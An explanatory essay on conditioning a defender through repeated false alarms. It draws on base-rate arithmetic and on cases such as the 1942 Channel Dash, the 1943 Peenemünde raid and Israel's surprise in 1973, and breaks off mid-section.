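# Conditioning a Defender with Repeated False Alarms

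## What is conditioning by false alarms?

Conditioning by false alarms is a form of military deception. An attacker repeats a threatening act, such as massing troops on a border, without following through, so that the defender reacts less when the threat is real. For example, a state mobilises its army and moves it to the frontier with a neighbour. The neighbour calls up its reserves, which takes workers out of factories and fields, and disperses its aircraft. The armies face each other for two weeks, and then the first army goes home. The same thing happens some months later and again the following year. Each time, the defender pays for its readiness, meaning the costly protective measures it takes on an alarm, and no attack follows. On the fourth or fifth round, its government mistakes the troops' arrival for another exercise and leaves the reservists at work, and this time the first state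 attacks.

This sequence does not require the attacker to hide its troops. Most deception begins with secrecy, and *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), a study for the CIA, puts "cover", the military word for secret-keeping and camouflage, at the centre of the subject. But a neighbour will usually notice an army on the move. The attacker can still conceal the timing of the attack and the meaning of the preparations. Before invading the Soviet Union in 1941, Germany passed off its build-up along the border as an exercise linked to an invasion of Britain. Repetition can hide the attacker's intentions without a cover story, because the earlier rounds give the defender an innocent explanation for the new preparations.

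Daniel and Herbig distinguish deceptions that leave a target unsure what to believe from deceptions that make it sure of something false. Repeated mobilisations can do either. A few may leave the defender guessing which one will end in war, while a long run may convince it that none will. False certainty helps the attacker more, since a confused defender still spreads its forces to cover the possibilities. It is also harder to produce, because prudent commanders keep some preparations in place for events they think unlikely. The attacker gains nothing if the defending government privately thinks it is watching an exercise but mobilises anyway.

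The US Army's *FM 90-2 Chapter 1*, part of its manual on battlefield deception, lists conditioning among the army's deception techniques. According to the manual, conditioning works because people often fail to notice small changes in what they are watching, even when the changes add up to a large one. An attacker can therefore make each exercise slightly bigger than the last, so that the final one, whose forces are fully ready for war, looks much like the one before it.

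### Hits, misses and false alarms

Some terms from the study of detectors help describe the problem. A hit is an alarm followed by an attack, and a miss is an attack with no alarm before it. A false alarm is a warning, or a reaction to a threatening act, that is not followed by an attack, whether or not anyone meant it to mislead. The threshold is how much evidence the watcher needs before raising the alarm. The base rate is the share of all watched cases in which the dangerous event occurs, and the predictive value is the share of alarms that are true.

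Suppose a defender with several hostile neighbours watches 1,000 troop movements over the years, and 10 of those movements are preparations for an attack. Its warning staff correctly judge 90% of the dangerous movements and 90% of the harmless ones.

| | Attack follows | No attack follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 (hits) | 99 (false alarms) | 108 |
| No alarm | 1 (miss) | 891 (correct silences) | 892 |
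| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The staff judge 900 of 1,000 movements correctly, but only 9 of their 108 alarms are true, a predictive value of one in twelve. Harmless movements outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1, so a low error rate on the harmless movements produces far more alarms than a high detection rate on the dangerous ones. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because an official who never raised the alarm would be right more often than the staff, 990 times in 1,000, but would miss every attack.

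The general formula comes from Bayes' rule. Write π for the base rate and q for the false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm), as *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) does for systems that search a population for rare targets, and let s be the share of dangerous cases that set one off. Then

predictive value = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π)).

With π = 0.01, s = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the share of alarms that are true is 0.009 / 0.108, or about 8 percent. To raise that share to half, the staff would have to cut their false-positive rate from 10 percent to about 0.9 percent while still catching 90 percent of attacks.

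A better detector would avoid the difficulty if the event stayed as common, but when the event is rarer, most alarms can still be false. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) repeats an example from the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson, in which a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test wrongly flags 1 percent of healthy people. If 10,000 people are tested, about 100 healthy people will test positive, compared with one who is ill. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) applies similar arithmetic to a search for alien transmissions, in which 10 signals in a million are artificial and the false-positive rate is only 0.1 percent. A search of a million signals produces about 1,000 false detections, so even if it finds all ten artificial signals, fewer than one detection in a hundred is genuine.

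People find this hard to take in. They hear that a test is accurate and conclude that a positive result is probably right. This error is called the base-rate fallacy, which *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) describes as underweighting the general probability of an event in favour of the specific evidence at hand. Specialists make this error too. In 2000, Axelsson warned designers of intrusion detectors, which look for attacks on computer networks, about the problem. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, judged that the fallacy was still in effect and that the field had no clear idea of how low a false-alarm rate it needed.

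The obvious remedy is to raise the threshold, but the warning staff would then probably miss more attacks. If they demanded more evidence, they might raise only 12 false alarms instead of 99, but catch only 6 of 10 attacks instead of 9. One alarm in three would then be true. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* analyzes a version of this tradeoff in which a system flags anyone who matches at least m suspicious attributes. As m rises, the number of innocent people who match by chance falls very fast. Past a certain point, the system also begins to miss real targets, and the predictive value improves more slowly or levels off. At the extreme, the system flags almost no one, though nearly every flag is correct.

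The *Living-off-the-Land* detector, which looks for malicious computer commands, was designed to accept more false alarms and have human analysts sift them, because a missed intrusion seemed worse. If a defender makes the same choice on a border, an attacker can set off the alarm with smaller and cheaper movements.

Conditioning differs from the ordinary base-rate problem because an attacker, unlike a disease or a radio signal, responds to the people looking for it. If one neighbour adds 36 mobilisations to those in the table, each complete enough to set off the alarm, there are 144 alarms but still only 9 hits, and the predictive value drops from one in twelve to one in sixteen. The warning staff have made no new mistakes of observation, since the troops and ammunition were real and only the intention to attack was missing. The neighbour, however, knows which mobilisation it means to follow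 through. Because the one-in-sixteen figure is an average over past rounds and the neighbour can change its behaviour at any time, it is an open question how far the defender should rely on that figure.

### Why a defender stops responding

The cry-wolf effect is a weaker or slower response to warnings after false alarms, whatever the cause. At least three causes can produce it, and they are easy to confuse because in each case an observer across the border sees the reserves stay at home.

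Habituation is the decline of a response to a repeated stimulus that has no consequences. It requires no reasoning: a sentry who has got up for the same siren on forty nights may get up more slowly on the forty-first, even though his estimate of the danger hasn't changed. Alert fatigue is a related problem in which people who work with alarms all day neglect them because they receive too many, or too many false ones.

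A lower estimate of the danger is a change of belief, and it may be a sensible one. A government that has seen twenty mobilisations and no attack has evidence that mobilisations don't usually lead to an attack. Its officials can be alert, read every report and still conclude that the twenty-first is probably an exercise too.

In practice, a mistaken estimate and habituation can be hard to separate. According to the US Army's manual, the Germans jammed British radar at the same time every day before three of their warships broke out of the port of Brest in February 1942. British operators blamed the interference on the atmosphere and did not treat it as a warning on the day of the breakout. That false belief was an error in their estimate, but the manual also describes them as having grown accustomed to the interference, which sounds more like habituation. Its short account does not show how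 much each contributed.

Repeated alarms can also drain the resources a defender needs to respond. A government may be fully attentive and think an attack as likely as ever, yet not mobilise because it lacks the resources to do so again. In 587, the emperor of the Sui dynasty in northern China asked Gao Jiong, a chief minister, how to prepare for the conquest of the Chen dynasty in the south. Gao advised sending troops to the border on exercise without attacking. The alerts would keep Chen's farmers from their fields, and its guards would be lax when the real attack came. The plan could reduce Chen's food supply even if its guards stayed vigilant. Sui conquered Chen in 589.

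The remedy depends on why the defender has become less responsive. Replacing the sentries may cure habituation, but it will not persuade a cabinet that has lowered its estimate of the danger, or fund more call-ups once the treasury has run out of money.

### Deliberate and accidental false alarms

Strictly speaking, conditioning is deliberate. The attacker repeats an act in order to dull the defender's response. But the 99 false alarms in the table could have happened without any such plan. Armies hold exercises for their own reasons, and some of these look like preparations for war. A nervous defender with a low threshold will also raise alarms over movements that a calmer one would ignore. A false alarm has much the same effect on a reservist sent home for the third time whether the enemy deceived his government or his government misread the signs, so an attacker can benefit from false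 alarms it never staged.

Some cases fall between the two. For much of the summer of 1968, Soviet troops exercised near the borders of Czechoslovakia. Daniel and colleagues interpret this as a way of preparing an invasion without openly committing to it. On their account, Moscow had not yet decided whether to invade, and if the Czechs had backed down, it could have sent the troops home without losing face. Observers would then have recorded a false alarm, although the threat was neither a bluff nor a mistake. They would also record a false alarm if a defender mobilised and the attacker, seeing that it had lost the advantage of surprise, called off an attack it had intended to make. The defender would then learn to distrust such warnings, even though this one was correct.

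This makes the historical record hard to interpret. Once a surprise attack has succeeded, every earlier exercise looks like part of a scheme, but evidence that the attacker planned it that way is often missing. Even when the attacker did plan a deception, its effect is hard to isolate. Daniel and Herbig ask whether Israel would have been just as confident before the Egyptian and Syrian attack in 1973 if its enemies had not planted signals of calm, and they conclude that one cannot know for sure in such cases.

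### Where a warning can be lost

A warning passes through several people before a country calls up its reservists. In Daniel and Herbig's account, monitors pick up signals through intercepts, satellites, diplomats or spies, and analysts use those signals to judge what the other side intends. Gatekeepers in the agencies and on command staffs choose what to forward to political or military leaders, who decide what to do. The warning can fail with the monitors, the analysts or the decision-makers.

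At the sensor, a signal may never arrive or may arrive garbled. The radar operators of 1942 worked at this stage, and because they explained the jamming away themselves, their superiors received no warning. An analyst may receive a signal intact but misread it or dismiss it as noise. Warnings of large mobilisations seldom fail at the sensor, since the troops are in plain view, so conditioning by repeated mobilisation mostly affects the people who interpret the reports and those who must pay for a response.

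Leaders can dismiss sound warnings from their subordinates. Dozens of clues to the German attack reached the Soviet side in 1941, but Stalin apparently dismissed them as provocations by Germany's enemies. Leaders may also wait for a degree of proof that never comes. Copple (2024) argues in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* that sorting warnings into "ambiguous" and "unambiguous" gives policymakers a false sense of security. After several false alarms, policymakers are strongly tempted to wait for an unambiguous warning, but an attacker whose preparations always look the same has no reason to provide one.

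A deliberate alarm can also have the opposite effect, with the defender believing it and striking first (pre-emption). According to Daniel and Herbig, two deception planners of the Second World War, one working for the Allies and one German, advised that a false threat should look ominous enough to make the target try to forestall it. Attacking is one way to do that.

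## How have attackers used false alarms, and how often has surprise followed?

Writers on deception often cite two Second World War operations as examples of planned conditioning. In February 1942 Germany jammed British coastal radar for some time before it sent three warships through the English Channel. In August 1943 British aircraft raided Berlin night after night before a heavy attack on a different target. Both attackers achieved surprise, but other factors also helped, and historians disagree about what the Germans did in 1942.

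### The Channel breakout, February 1942

The battlecruisers Scharnhorst and Gneisenau had been in the French port of Brest since March 1941, and the heavy cruiser Prinz Eugen joined them in June. The Royal Air Force (RAF) bombed them repeatedly, and in January 1942 Hitler ordered them home to Germany. The shortest route ran through the Straits of Dover, within reach of British radar, guns and aircraft. Byford, in *‘Executive Fuller!’*, an article in the RAF's journal, explains that Hitler expected the British to react slowly once surprised. The planners therefore decided that the ships would leave Brest after dark for a long start and pass Dover in daylight despite the risk.

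Jamming could hide the ships from coastal radar by filling the receivers with noise, but a sudden burst on the morning of the operation would have alerted the British. According to Byford, General Wolfgang Martini, who ran the Luftwaffe's signals service, avoided this by starting early. Over two weeks he made the jamming slightly longer and stronger, so that British operators grew used to it. Watch officers who found the noise suspicious gained a reputation as scaremongers.

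Other accounts differ on the details. The Canadian War Museum's *Canadian History of RADAR* also describes a gradual increase, but over three days. The US Army's deception manual says the Germans jammed at the same time every day and mentions no increase. In a chapter ibiblio reproduces as *Coastal Warfare*, Stephen Roskill, the official British naval historian, writes only that jamming had occurred intermittently for some weeks. The official history of the RAF, also on ibiblio, describes about an hour of intermittent jamming on the morning itself.

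There is good evidence that the Germans jammed the radar beforehand and that the British came to disregard the jamming. The evidence that the jamming increased steadily each day is weaker. Byford takes this claim from a history that Peter Kemp published in 1975, and the accounts that include it disagree about how long the increase lasted. Roskill writes that on the day of the breakout the British began to take the jamming seriously when it changed from intermittent to continuous. This fits poorly with a steady increase, because if Martini had been raising the level smoothly towards what he needed that day, the last step should have been too small to notice.

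The ships left Brest at about 10.45 on the evening of 11 February, after a British air raid had delayed them. By dawn they were well up the Channel, with German fighters overhead. British radar picked up the fighters from about 8.25, but Roskill notes that German aircraft often appeared in that area and nobody saw anything unusual in them. By Byford's count, the Luftwaffe had flown 450 rehearsal sorties since 22 January. Those flights may have helped make the fighters look ordinary on radar, intentionally or not.

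The jamming began at about 9.20. The British took an hour to see its significance according to Roskill, and about two hours according to McMurtrie (1946), *Why 'Scharnhorst' and 'Gneisenau' Escaped*, a summary of the official Board of Enquiry's report. Despite the jamming, according to the RAF, one new radar set on the cliffs above Dover held a solid track of something moving north-east at 25 knots, which the staff at first took for air-sea rescue aircraft. By about 10.20 the jamming had begun to work against the Germans, because it and the radar echoes of two very large ships led the fighter headquarters for south-east England to send out another reconnaissance flight.

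Two senior RAF officers had seen the ships before that flight did. They took off at 10.10 to look for stray German fighters, in weather they thought too bad for their younger pilots, and flew over the German fleet at 10.42. They kept radio silence and reported the sighting only after landing at about 11.10. By then the ships had been at sea for more than twelve hours.

Conditioning can explain only the last hour or two of that time. The ships got through the night because three air patrols failed to detect them. The aircraft watching Brest had to turn back with a faulty radar, which left a gap of some hours, and the aircraft that followed it also missed the ships. The second patrol's radar also failed, and no aircraft replaced it. Commanders recalled the third patrol early because they expected fog. Nobody told the naval headquarters at Dover how little the patrols had covered, so commanders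 there assumed the ships were still in port. Codebreakers could not correct that assumption in time. *The Channel Dash*, a history note from the US National Security Agency, reports that they did not decrypt the German naval messages of 10 to 12 February until the 15th.

On 2 February the British Admiralty predicted that the ships would come up the Channel and described their likely escort. Its main error was to expect them off Dover in the dark. When dawn came without a reported sighting, commanders stood down the forces they had kept ready overnight.

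The alert also kept Bomber Command's aircraft from training or attacking other targets, because from 4 February it held all those available at two hours' notice. When the Germans had not moved after some days, it put a hundred bombers on four hours' notice and released the rest, without telling the Admiralty. The warning was correct, but it had looked false for a week, and Bomber Command relaxed the alert just before the Germans moved.

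The lost hour or two still had some value to the Germans. The first bombers were not ready to attack until about three hours after the order, and by then the cloud was low and the light was fading. Scharnhorst struck a mine at 2.31 p.m. and stopped, and Byford thinks some bombers might have found her there if they had set out an hour earlier. The Board of Enquiry agreed that earlier attention to the jamming might have led to earlier detection, but doubted that the available forces could have crippled the ships even if the British had known of their departure at once.

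All three ships reached Germany. Daniel and colleagues separate three aims of any deception: to shape what the target believes, to influence what it does, and to gain from what it does. They argue that success should be judged by the gain. By that standard, the breakout did less for Germany than its reputation suggests. The German naval staff called it a tactical victory and a strategic defeat, because the ships had threatened Atlantic convoys far more from Brest than they did from home waters.

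### The Peenemünde diversion, August 1943

On the night of 17 August 1943 the RAF sent 597 bombers to attack Peenemünde, the research station on the Baltic coast where Germany was developing the V-2 rocket. They flew by moonlight, which helped the crews aim but also made it easier for German night fighters to find them, so the planners needed to keep the fighters away during the attack.

They had prepared for this by sending a few Mosquitoes, which were fast light bombers, on small raids night after night to Berlin, about 180 kilometres to the south. On the night of the real attack, eight Mosquitoes went there again and dropped flares like those that opened a heavy raid. German controllers sent 203 fighters to defend Berlin, where they found no bomber fleet. Some of the fighters reached Peenemünde in time to catch the last wave of bombers, which suffered most of the night's losses.

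The RAF lost 40 of its 597 bombers, a substantial loss of 6.7 percent. It lost about 8 percent of its force in a heavy raid on Berlin six nights later. But the bombers at Peenemünde were flying in bright moonlight, and the RAF would probably have lost many more if the fighters had also met the earlier waves.

It is less clear what the preparatory raids contributed. The Germans sent up 203 fighters, so they had not simply learned to ignore Mosquitoes over Berlin. The earlier raids could have taught them that aircraft coming from that direction were heading for Berlin. The German response at Peenemünde was weak because so much of it had gone to the capital, so this was a case of misdirection as much as of a dulled response.

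The Germans may have needed little conditioning, because Berlin was the most obvious target in the region and the flares alone might have drawn the fighters there. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, argues from experimental psychology that it is far easier to strengthen a belief people already hold than to replace it, because they fit new information into what they already expect. The RAF did not have to convince the Germans of anything unlikely. Nobody can now say how many fighters would have gone to Berlin if the eight Mosquitoes sent on 17 August had been the first.

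### Small increases and exact repetition

If the story of daily lengthening is true, the 1942 jamming worked on a different principle from the Berlin raids. If the Germans had begun with five minutes of jamming and added 10 percent each day, they would have been jamming for about 19 minutes after two weeks. An operator who compared each morning with the one before would have noticed little change, even though the jamming had nearly quadrupled. Gradual increase therefore depends on a defender who judges what is normal by recent events, and some software that learns what is normal has the same weakness.

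Heuer describes the same weakness in intelligence offices. Analysts usually receive information in small pieces, and no single piece is enough to change their minds. An American review after the 1973 Arab-Israeli war found that analysts had hastily compared each day's reports with the previous day's, without going back over the accumulated evidence.

When the false alarms are identical, there is no trend to discover, so a longer memory doesn't help the defender in the same way. A sentry who remembers forty identical nights will expect another. But the attacker is more tightly constrained, because the real operation has to resemble the rehearsals until it is too late to respond. The RAF could not make 597 bombers look like eight, so it could only make the Germans think they knew where the bombers were going.

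A deceiver can also produce a false alarm by letting the date of a threatened attack pass. Before the Allied landing in Sicily in 1943, the British planted the threat of invasions elsewhere in the Mediterranean and then simulated postponing them twice. Daniel and colleagues cite later German testimony of confusion about where and when to expect an attack.

### How often surprise followed

Single operations cannot show whether false alarms make surprise more likely, because a writer who looks for successful examples will find them. *Deception Maxims*, a CIA-sponsored study dated April 1980, compared battles with and without earlier false alerts, using a list of battles between 1914 and 1973 that Barton Whaley, an American historian of deception, had compiled. The attacker achieved surprise in 24 of the 26 battles that followed false alerts (92 percent) and in 132 of the 198 that did not (67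 percent). If false alerts had no connection with surprise, a gap at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about four times in a thousand.

However, attackers had used some other deception, such as a feint or a planted document, in 23 of the 26 battles with false alerts, but in only 115 of the 198 without. Other deception goes with surprise much more strongly than false alerts do. Attackers who used it achieved surprise in 129 of 138 battles, and those who did not in 27 of 86. To see what false alerts add, one has to compare battles that were alike in their use of other deception. The percentages in the table and the figures after it are calculated from the study's published table.

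| Battles in which the attacker achieved surprise | After false alerts | Without false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| All battles | 24 of 26 (92%) | 132 of 198 (67%) |
| Other deception used | 23 of 23 (100%) | 106 of 115 (92%) |
| No other deception | 1 of 3 (33%) | 26 of 83 (31%) |

Accounting for other deception shrinks the gap from 26 percentage points to 7. If false alerts made no difference, the 26 battles that followed them would have ended in surprise at the rates in the right-hand column. The 23 with other deception would have produced about 21 surprises and the three without it about one, for a total of 22. The actual number was 24, so false alerts are associated with about two extra surprises.

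Two extra surprises could easily be chance. Attackers who used deception failed to achieve surprise nine times, and all nine failures fell among the 115 battles without false alerts. If the nine had been scattered at random over all 138 battles with deception, the probability of that happening would be

C(115, 9) / C(138, 9) ≈ 0.18,

where C(n, 9) is the number of ways to choose nine battles out of n. This is the one-sided p-value of Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables. A result that chance alone would produce nearly one time in five is weak evidence of an effect.

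It is also weak evidence that there is no effect. Surprise was already so common in battles with other deception, at 92 percent, that false alerts could have raised the rate by at most 8 points. An effect would be easiest to detect in battles without other deception, where attackers usually failed to achieve surprise. Only three of those followed false alerts, and one more surprise among them would have doubled the rate from 33 to 67 percent.

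The study reports that false alerts were rarely a planned part of the deception. This largely answers one objection to splitting the table, which is that if deception planners staged the alerts, comparing only battles with deception would hide some of the alerts' effect. Other circumstances could produce both. A long confrontation, for instance, gives a defender more occasions for mistaken alarms and an attacker more time to prepare a deception, so the two would tend to occur together even if neither caused the other.

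### What the list of battles leaves out

Attackers used deception in 62 percent of the cases on Whaley's list and achieved surprise in 70 percent, but those rates may not hold for warfare in general because the list is not a random sample of battles. Whaley was studying surprise and deception, and he worked from published histories, which cover some battles far more fully than others. Heuer also warns that successful deceptions attract historians and stick in the memory, while comparable operations without deception do not. A history written from the defender's side may omit a failed deception because the defender never noticed it.

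The record of false alerts is probably biased in the same direction. After a surprise attack, investigators ask what warnings came beforehand and why nobody acted on them, and they find the earlier alerts that came to nothing. A country that was prepared for an attack has little reason to search its files for old false alarms. Some of the 198 battles listed without false alerts may therefore have had them, especially those where the defender was ready. This would make false alerts look more closely tied to surprise than they were.

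Coding each battle as a surprise or not also hides differences in what surprised the defender. Whaley distinguished surprise about the attacker's intention from surprise about the time, place, strength and method of attack. In February 1942, the British knew that the German ships would probably break out and had guessed the route, but they were wrong about the hour. A yes-or-no entry would count that as a surprise, alongside cases in which the defender expected no attack at all.

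The most important limitation for a defender is that the list includes only battles. An army that mobilised five times and went home each time would not appear on it. The figure of 24 in 26 therefore covers only attacks that followed false alerts. To work out the predictive value of an alarm, one would also have to count the mobilisations that never led to a battle.

### False alarms that nobody planned

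Pearl Harbor is the best-known example of a surprise attack that followed unplanned false alarms. In June 1940 the War Department ordered the army in Hawaii onto full alert against a possible trans-Pacific raid. The alert lasted for weeks, and no raid came. On the morning of 7 December 1941, the destroyer Ward reported attacking a submarine near the harbour entrance about an hour before the first bombs fell. Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet, later testified that he had waited for confirmation because there had been so many false reports of submarines.

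Japan had staged none of these alarms, but it was deceiving the Americans in other ways. Its carriers kept radio silence on their way to Hawaii while stations in Japan imitated their signals. The American fleet might have been surprised even without the earlier false alarms. In the 23 battles in the table that combined false alerts with other deception, it is difficult to separate the effects of the two, even when studying one battle closely.

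The defenders of Darwin, in northern Australia, probably lost about twenty minutes of warning because of earlier false alarms. On 19 February 1942, a missionary on an island to the north radioed that a large formation of aircraft was passing overhead. Air force officers in Darwin had dealt with earlier alarms caused by friendly aircraft, and they knew that a group of American fighters was on its way back to the town. They concluded that the missionary had seen those fighters, and the sirens sounded only as the Japanese attack was beginning. Because they knew about the returning fighters, the officers might have made the same mistake without the earlier alarms.

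In Korea the false alarms went on for much longer. In the year before June 1950, American and South Korean intelligence received repeated reports that the North was about to invade, some giving dates that passed without an invasion. Fighting along the border was common, so even gunfire did not show that a war had started. The South Korean army went on alert in June, but its commanders lifted the alert on the night of the 23rd, and many soldiers left for the weekend. North Korea invaded early on Sunday the 25th. The South Korean commanders may have feared an attack as much as ever, but they could not keep their men in barracks indefinitely.

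American forces in South Vietnam, by contrast, were on alert when the main attack of the 1968 Tet offensive came. Some communist units had attacked a day early, on 30 January, and given the plan away. The American command cancelled the holiday truce where it still applied and ordered its troops to maximum alert. But it had issued such orders often, and many units treated this one as routine and took few extra precautions. That night and early the next morning, communist forces attacked Saigon and many other towns, and a small team broke into the grounds of the American embassy.

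## Did earlier false alarms cause Israel's surprise in 1973 and 2023?

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on the afternoon of 6 October 1973. Egypt had been holding exercises along the Suez Canal for five years, and Israel mistook its final preparations for another one. Egypt certainly hid those preparations inside a familiar exercise, and writers on deception often treat the war as the model case of conditioning. It is much less certain that Egypt staged the earlier alarms to condition Israel. Israel might also have mobilised too late without them, because Israeli intelligence had a separate reason for thinking that Egypt would not fight.

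### The alarms before October 1973

Israel had captured the Sinai peninsula from Egypt in 1967, and the two armies faced each other across the Suez Canal. Most of Israel's fighting strength was in its reserves. According to Tovy's *From Maneuvers to War*, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) counted on 24 to 48 hours' warning of an attack. In that time the reservists would reach the front and the air force would attack the enemy's air defences.

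From 1968 the Egyptian army held exercises each spring and autumn under the code name Tahrir, or "liberation". In The Cairo Review's *Israel and the United States Did Not See the 1973 War Coming*, the Israeli historian Zaki Shalom recalls that these took place almost every year. Each time, some Israelis feared an invasion of Sinai, but none came. Anwar Sadat, who became president in 1970, also made threats. According to Cohen and Davis's *Excessive Reliance on Deterrence Theory*, he twice proclaimed a "year of decision" and then took no action.

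A more specific warning came in November 1972, when sources of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reported that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December and then prepare for something larger. Israel State Archives' *December 1972* summarises the meetings that followed. Eli Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence, put the chance of an attempt to cross the Canal at "close to zero". Several ministers objected to relying so heavily on what would be logical for Egypt, and Prime Minister Golda Meir said that war was illogical but might happen anyway. David Elazar, the IDF's chief of staff, accepted Zeira's estimate but kept preparing. Some weeks later, Israel heard that Sadat had dropped the plan for the moment.

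In the spring of 1973, reports described artillery and bridging equipment gathering on the Egyptian bank. On 24 April Zeira told the cabinet of warnings that Egypt and Syria would attack together within a month. According to The Jerusalem Post's report on the released minutes, he still thought Egypt was unlikely to open fire in May. During an alert code-named Blue-White, the IDF formed a new armoured division, moved stores closer to the front and revised its plan for a two-front war. The attack was expected around the middle of May but did not come. The IDF stood down, and Tovy writes that Zeira's reputation in the army improved.

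### The last ten days

The signs in the autumn came from both fronts. On 13 September Israeli fighters shot down twelve Syrian aircraft, so Israeli commanders expected limited retaliation from Syria. King Hussein of Jordan secretly visited Israel on 25 September, according to Brookings, and warned Meir that the Syrian army was in position to attack. Military Intelligence judged that Syria might raid the Golan Heights, which Israel had also held since 1967, but would not start a full war without Egypt.

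On 27 September Egypt called up about 140,000 reservists for an exercise named Tahrir 41, due to run from 1 to 7 October. Israel knew the exercise's outline. The orders set a goal of conquering all of Sinai in seven days, which the Egyptian army plainly could not do, and Tovy thinks this helped convince Israel that it was only an exercise. On 4 October Egypt announced that it was sending home 20,000 troops, about a seventh of the number called up, but this looked like the start of the usual stand-down.

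The Egyptians also used repetition on a smaller scale to move equipment forward. Convoys drove bridging gear to the Canal, hid some of it there and drove back west, and they did this several times in different places. Units trained beside the high sand bank on the Egyptian side and then withdrew, leaving some men behind under cover. An Israeli lookout who saw the trucks and troops leave had reason to think the front was returning to normal, though each round left more men or equipment near the Canal. On the morning of the attack, Egyptian soldiers were still fishing and swimming in the Canal. Division commanders learned the date of the war only on 3 October and battalion commanders on the 5th, so for most of that week nearly everyone in the army thought they were on exercise and behaved that way.

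Late on 4 October Israeli intelligence learned that the Soviet Union was sending aircraft to evacuate the families of its personnel from Egypt and Syria. Nobody could explain this as part of an exercise. The next morning Elazar cancelled leave, put the regular army on its highest alert and sent more tanks to the Golan. INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* stresses that he did so although Zeira still considered war extremely unlikely. But he didn't call up the reserves, because he expected a clearer warning first. Five of the six senior analysts covering Egypt and Syria in Military Intelligence's research division now thought war certain or highly likely, but the country's leaders didn't know this. The review they received that day listed the warning signs at length but concluded that the probability of war was low.

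The clear warning came at 3.50 a.m. on 6 October, when Meir's military secretary telephoned her with a message from the head of the Mossad. The Mossad chief had gone to London to meet a highly placed source, the Egyptian Ashraf Marwan, who said that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior* reproduces the telegram that followed, which gave the time of the attack as "towards evening" and reported that two more divisions had moved from Cairo to the front. Israel began to mobilise that morning, but the attack came at about two in the afternoon, when most reserve units were not ready.

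### How often Egypt mobilised, and what the alert cost

It is uncertain whether Egypt mobilised about twenty times in 1973 before it attacked, and whether the spring alert cost Israel $10 million, although popular accounts often repeat both figures.

Tovy gives no total for the mobilisations. The name Tahrir 41 suggests forty earlier exercises, but one each spring and autumn from 1968 would make only about a dozen by October 1973. Segal, Ahn and Jalota, in *The Yom Kippur War*, call the October 1973 reservists "Liberation 23", which would fit 22 earlier call-ups. Shalom's "almost every year" implies about five major exercises. These figures could all be right, since annual exercises, seasonal exercises and reservist call-ups are different events, but none is a count of Israeli alarms. Israel may have watched Egypt call up reservists more than twenty times, but it went on costly alerts far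 less often. If the cost of responding wore Israel down, the number of Israeli alerts matters more than the number of Egyptian exercises.

Cohen and Davis describe the expense of the spring alert only as considerable. One source of the $10 million figure is a story Sadat told after the war, in which Moshe Dayan, Israel's defence minister, complained that Sadat had twice made him mobilise at that cost. Sadat was not a neutral source, since the story made him look clever.

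Historians also disagree about whether the alarm caused any mobilisation. Tovy writes that the IDF began to call up reserves because of the Egyptian build-up. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013), which draws on the minutes of government and general staff meetings, argues that the reservists came for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. On this account, Israel's leaders did not think war was imminent and took measures for the medium and long term. This view fits Tovy's own statement that in April 1973 Elazar told colleagues he did not expect a war before the middle of 1977.

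If the call-up was for the parade, its cost cannot have discouraged Israel from responding to the next alarm. The IDF could still have drawn a lesson from the spring, because Zeira had correctly predicted that there would be no war in May.

### Was the spring scare a bluff?

Sadat wrote after the war that he never meant to attack in May 1973 and had created the scare to deceive Israel. If so, it was a textbook case of conditioning. It was also risky, because an Egyptian build-up in Sinai in 1967 had ended with Israel striking first.

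Some evidence suggests that Sadat was more serious than he later claimed. Cohen and Davis cite a CIA report of May 1973 in which well-informed Egyptians called it naive to think that he was bluffing. They add that Soviet leaders warned Henry Kissinger, then the American national security adviser, in May and June that the Arabs meant to fight. Segal and colleagues cite a 7 July memo to Kissinger in which King Hussein reported that Syria had planned to attack the Golan in June and might still do so at any time. None of this proves that Egypt intended to attack in May, because a bluffing government also wants others to hear that it is serious, and a government can be serious about going to war without having chosen a date.

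Egypt's conduct in the summer of 1973 fits poorly with a plan to make Israel less responsive through repeated false alarms. In Tovy's account, the Israeli alert was a problem for the Egyptians, who then had to lull Israeli intelligence again. Their deception team spread stories about badly maintained weapons, the damage from Sadat's expulsion of Soviet advisers in 1972, and quarrels with Syria. Sadat's speeches became milder and focused on the economy. If the Egyptians had believed that each scare made Israel less likely to respond, they would have had little reason to persuade it that there was nothing to fear.

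*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* rejects the common view that Egypt was about to attack in the spring and that Israeli measures deterred it. Egypt could still have been preparing for a war later in the year, so the scare was not necessarily a bluff. The Israeli government took this possibility seriously enough to order the IDF to be ready for war by the end of the summer. If Egypt was preparing for a later war, the spring warning was a few months early, and the IDF's mistake was to ignore the order when the time came.

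Egyptian orders and Sadat's messages to Syria could settle whether Egypt postponed a real attack in May or was bluffing. Records of a postponed attack should include a date and a cancellation, while records of a bluff should include instructions to display troops and probably some assessment of how Israel reacted. A lack of battle orders among the lower ranks would prove little, because in October most of the army learned of the war only at the last moment. Tovy considers Egypt's intentions in May unclear and notes that archives that might explain Sadat's choices before the war are not available.

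How much credit Zeira deserved depends on why Egypt did not attack in May. He had predicted that it would not, because he thought it was too weak. If Sadat had only postponed the attack, Zeira was right about May for the wrong reason, and his colleagues could not judge from that success whether to trust him in October.

### Why Israel did not call up its reserves

The case for planned conditioning rests mainly on the autumn exercise. Tovy traces the idea to Soviet doctrine, which recommended launching a war from a large manoeuvre, and to the Soviet invasions of Hungary and Czechoslovakia. But the Tahrir exercises began in 1968, while Sadat decided on a limited war only in October 1972, and the deception team started work a few months before the attack. The early exercises therefore cannot have been part of a plan for October 1973. Egypt was already holding regular exercises because its army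 needed to practise crossing a canal, and the planners made use of them.

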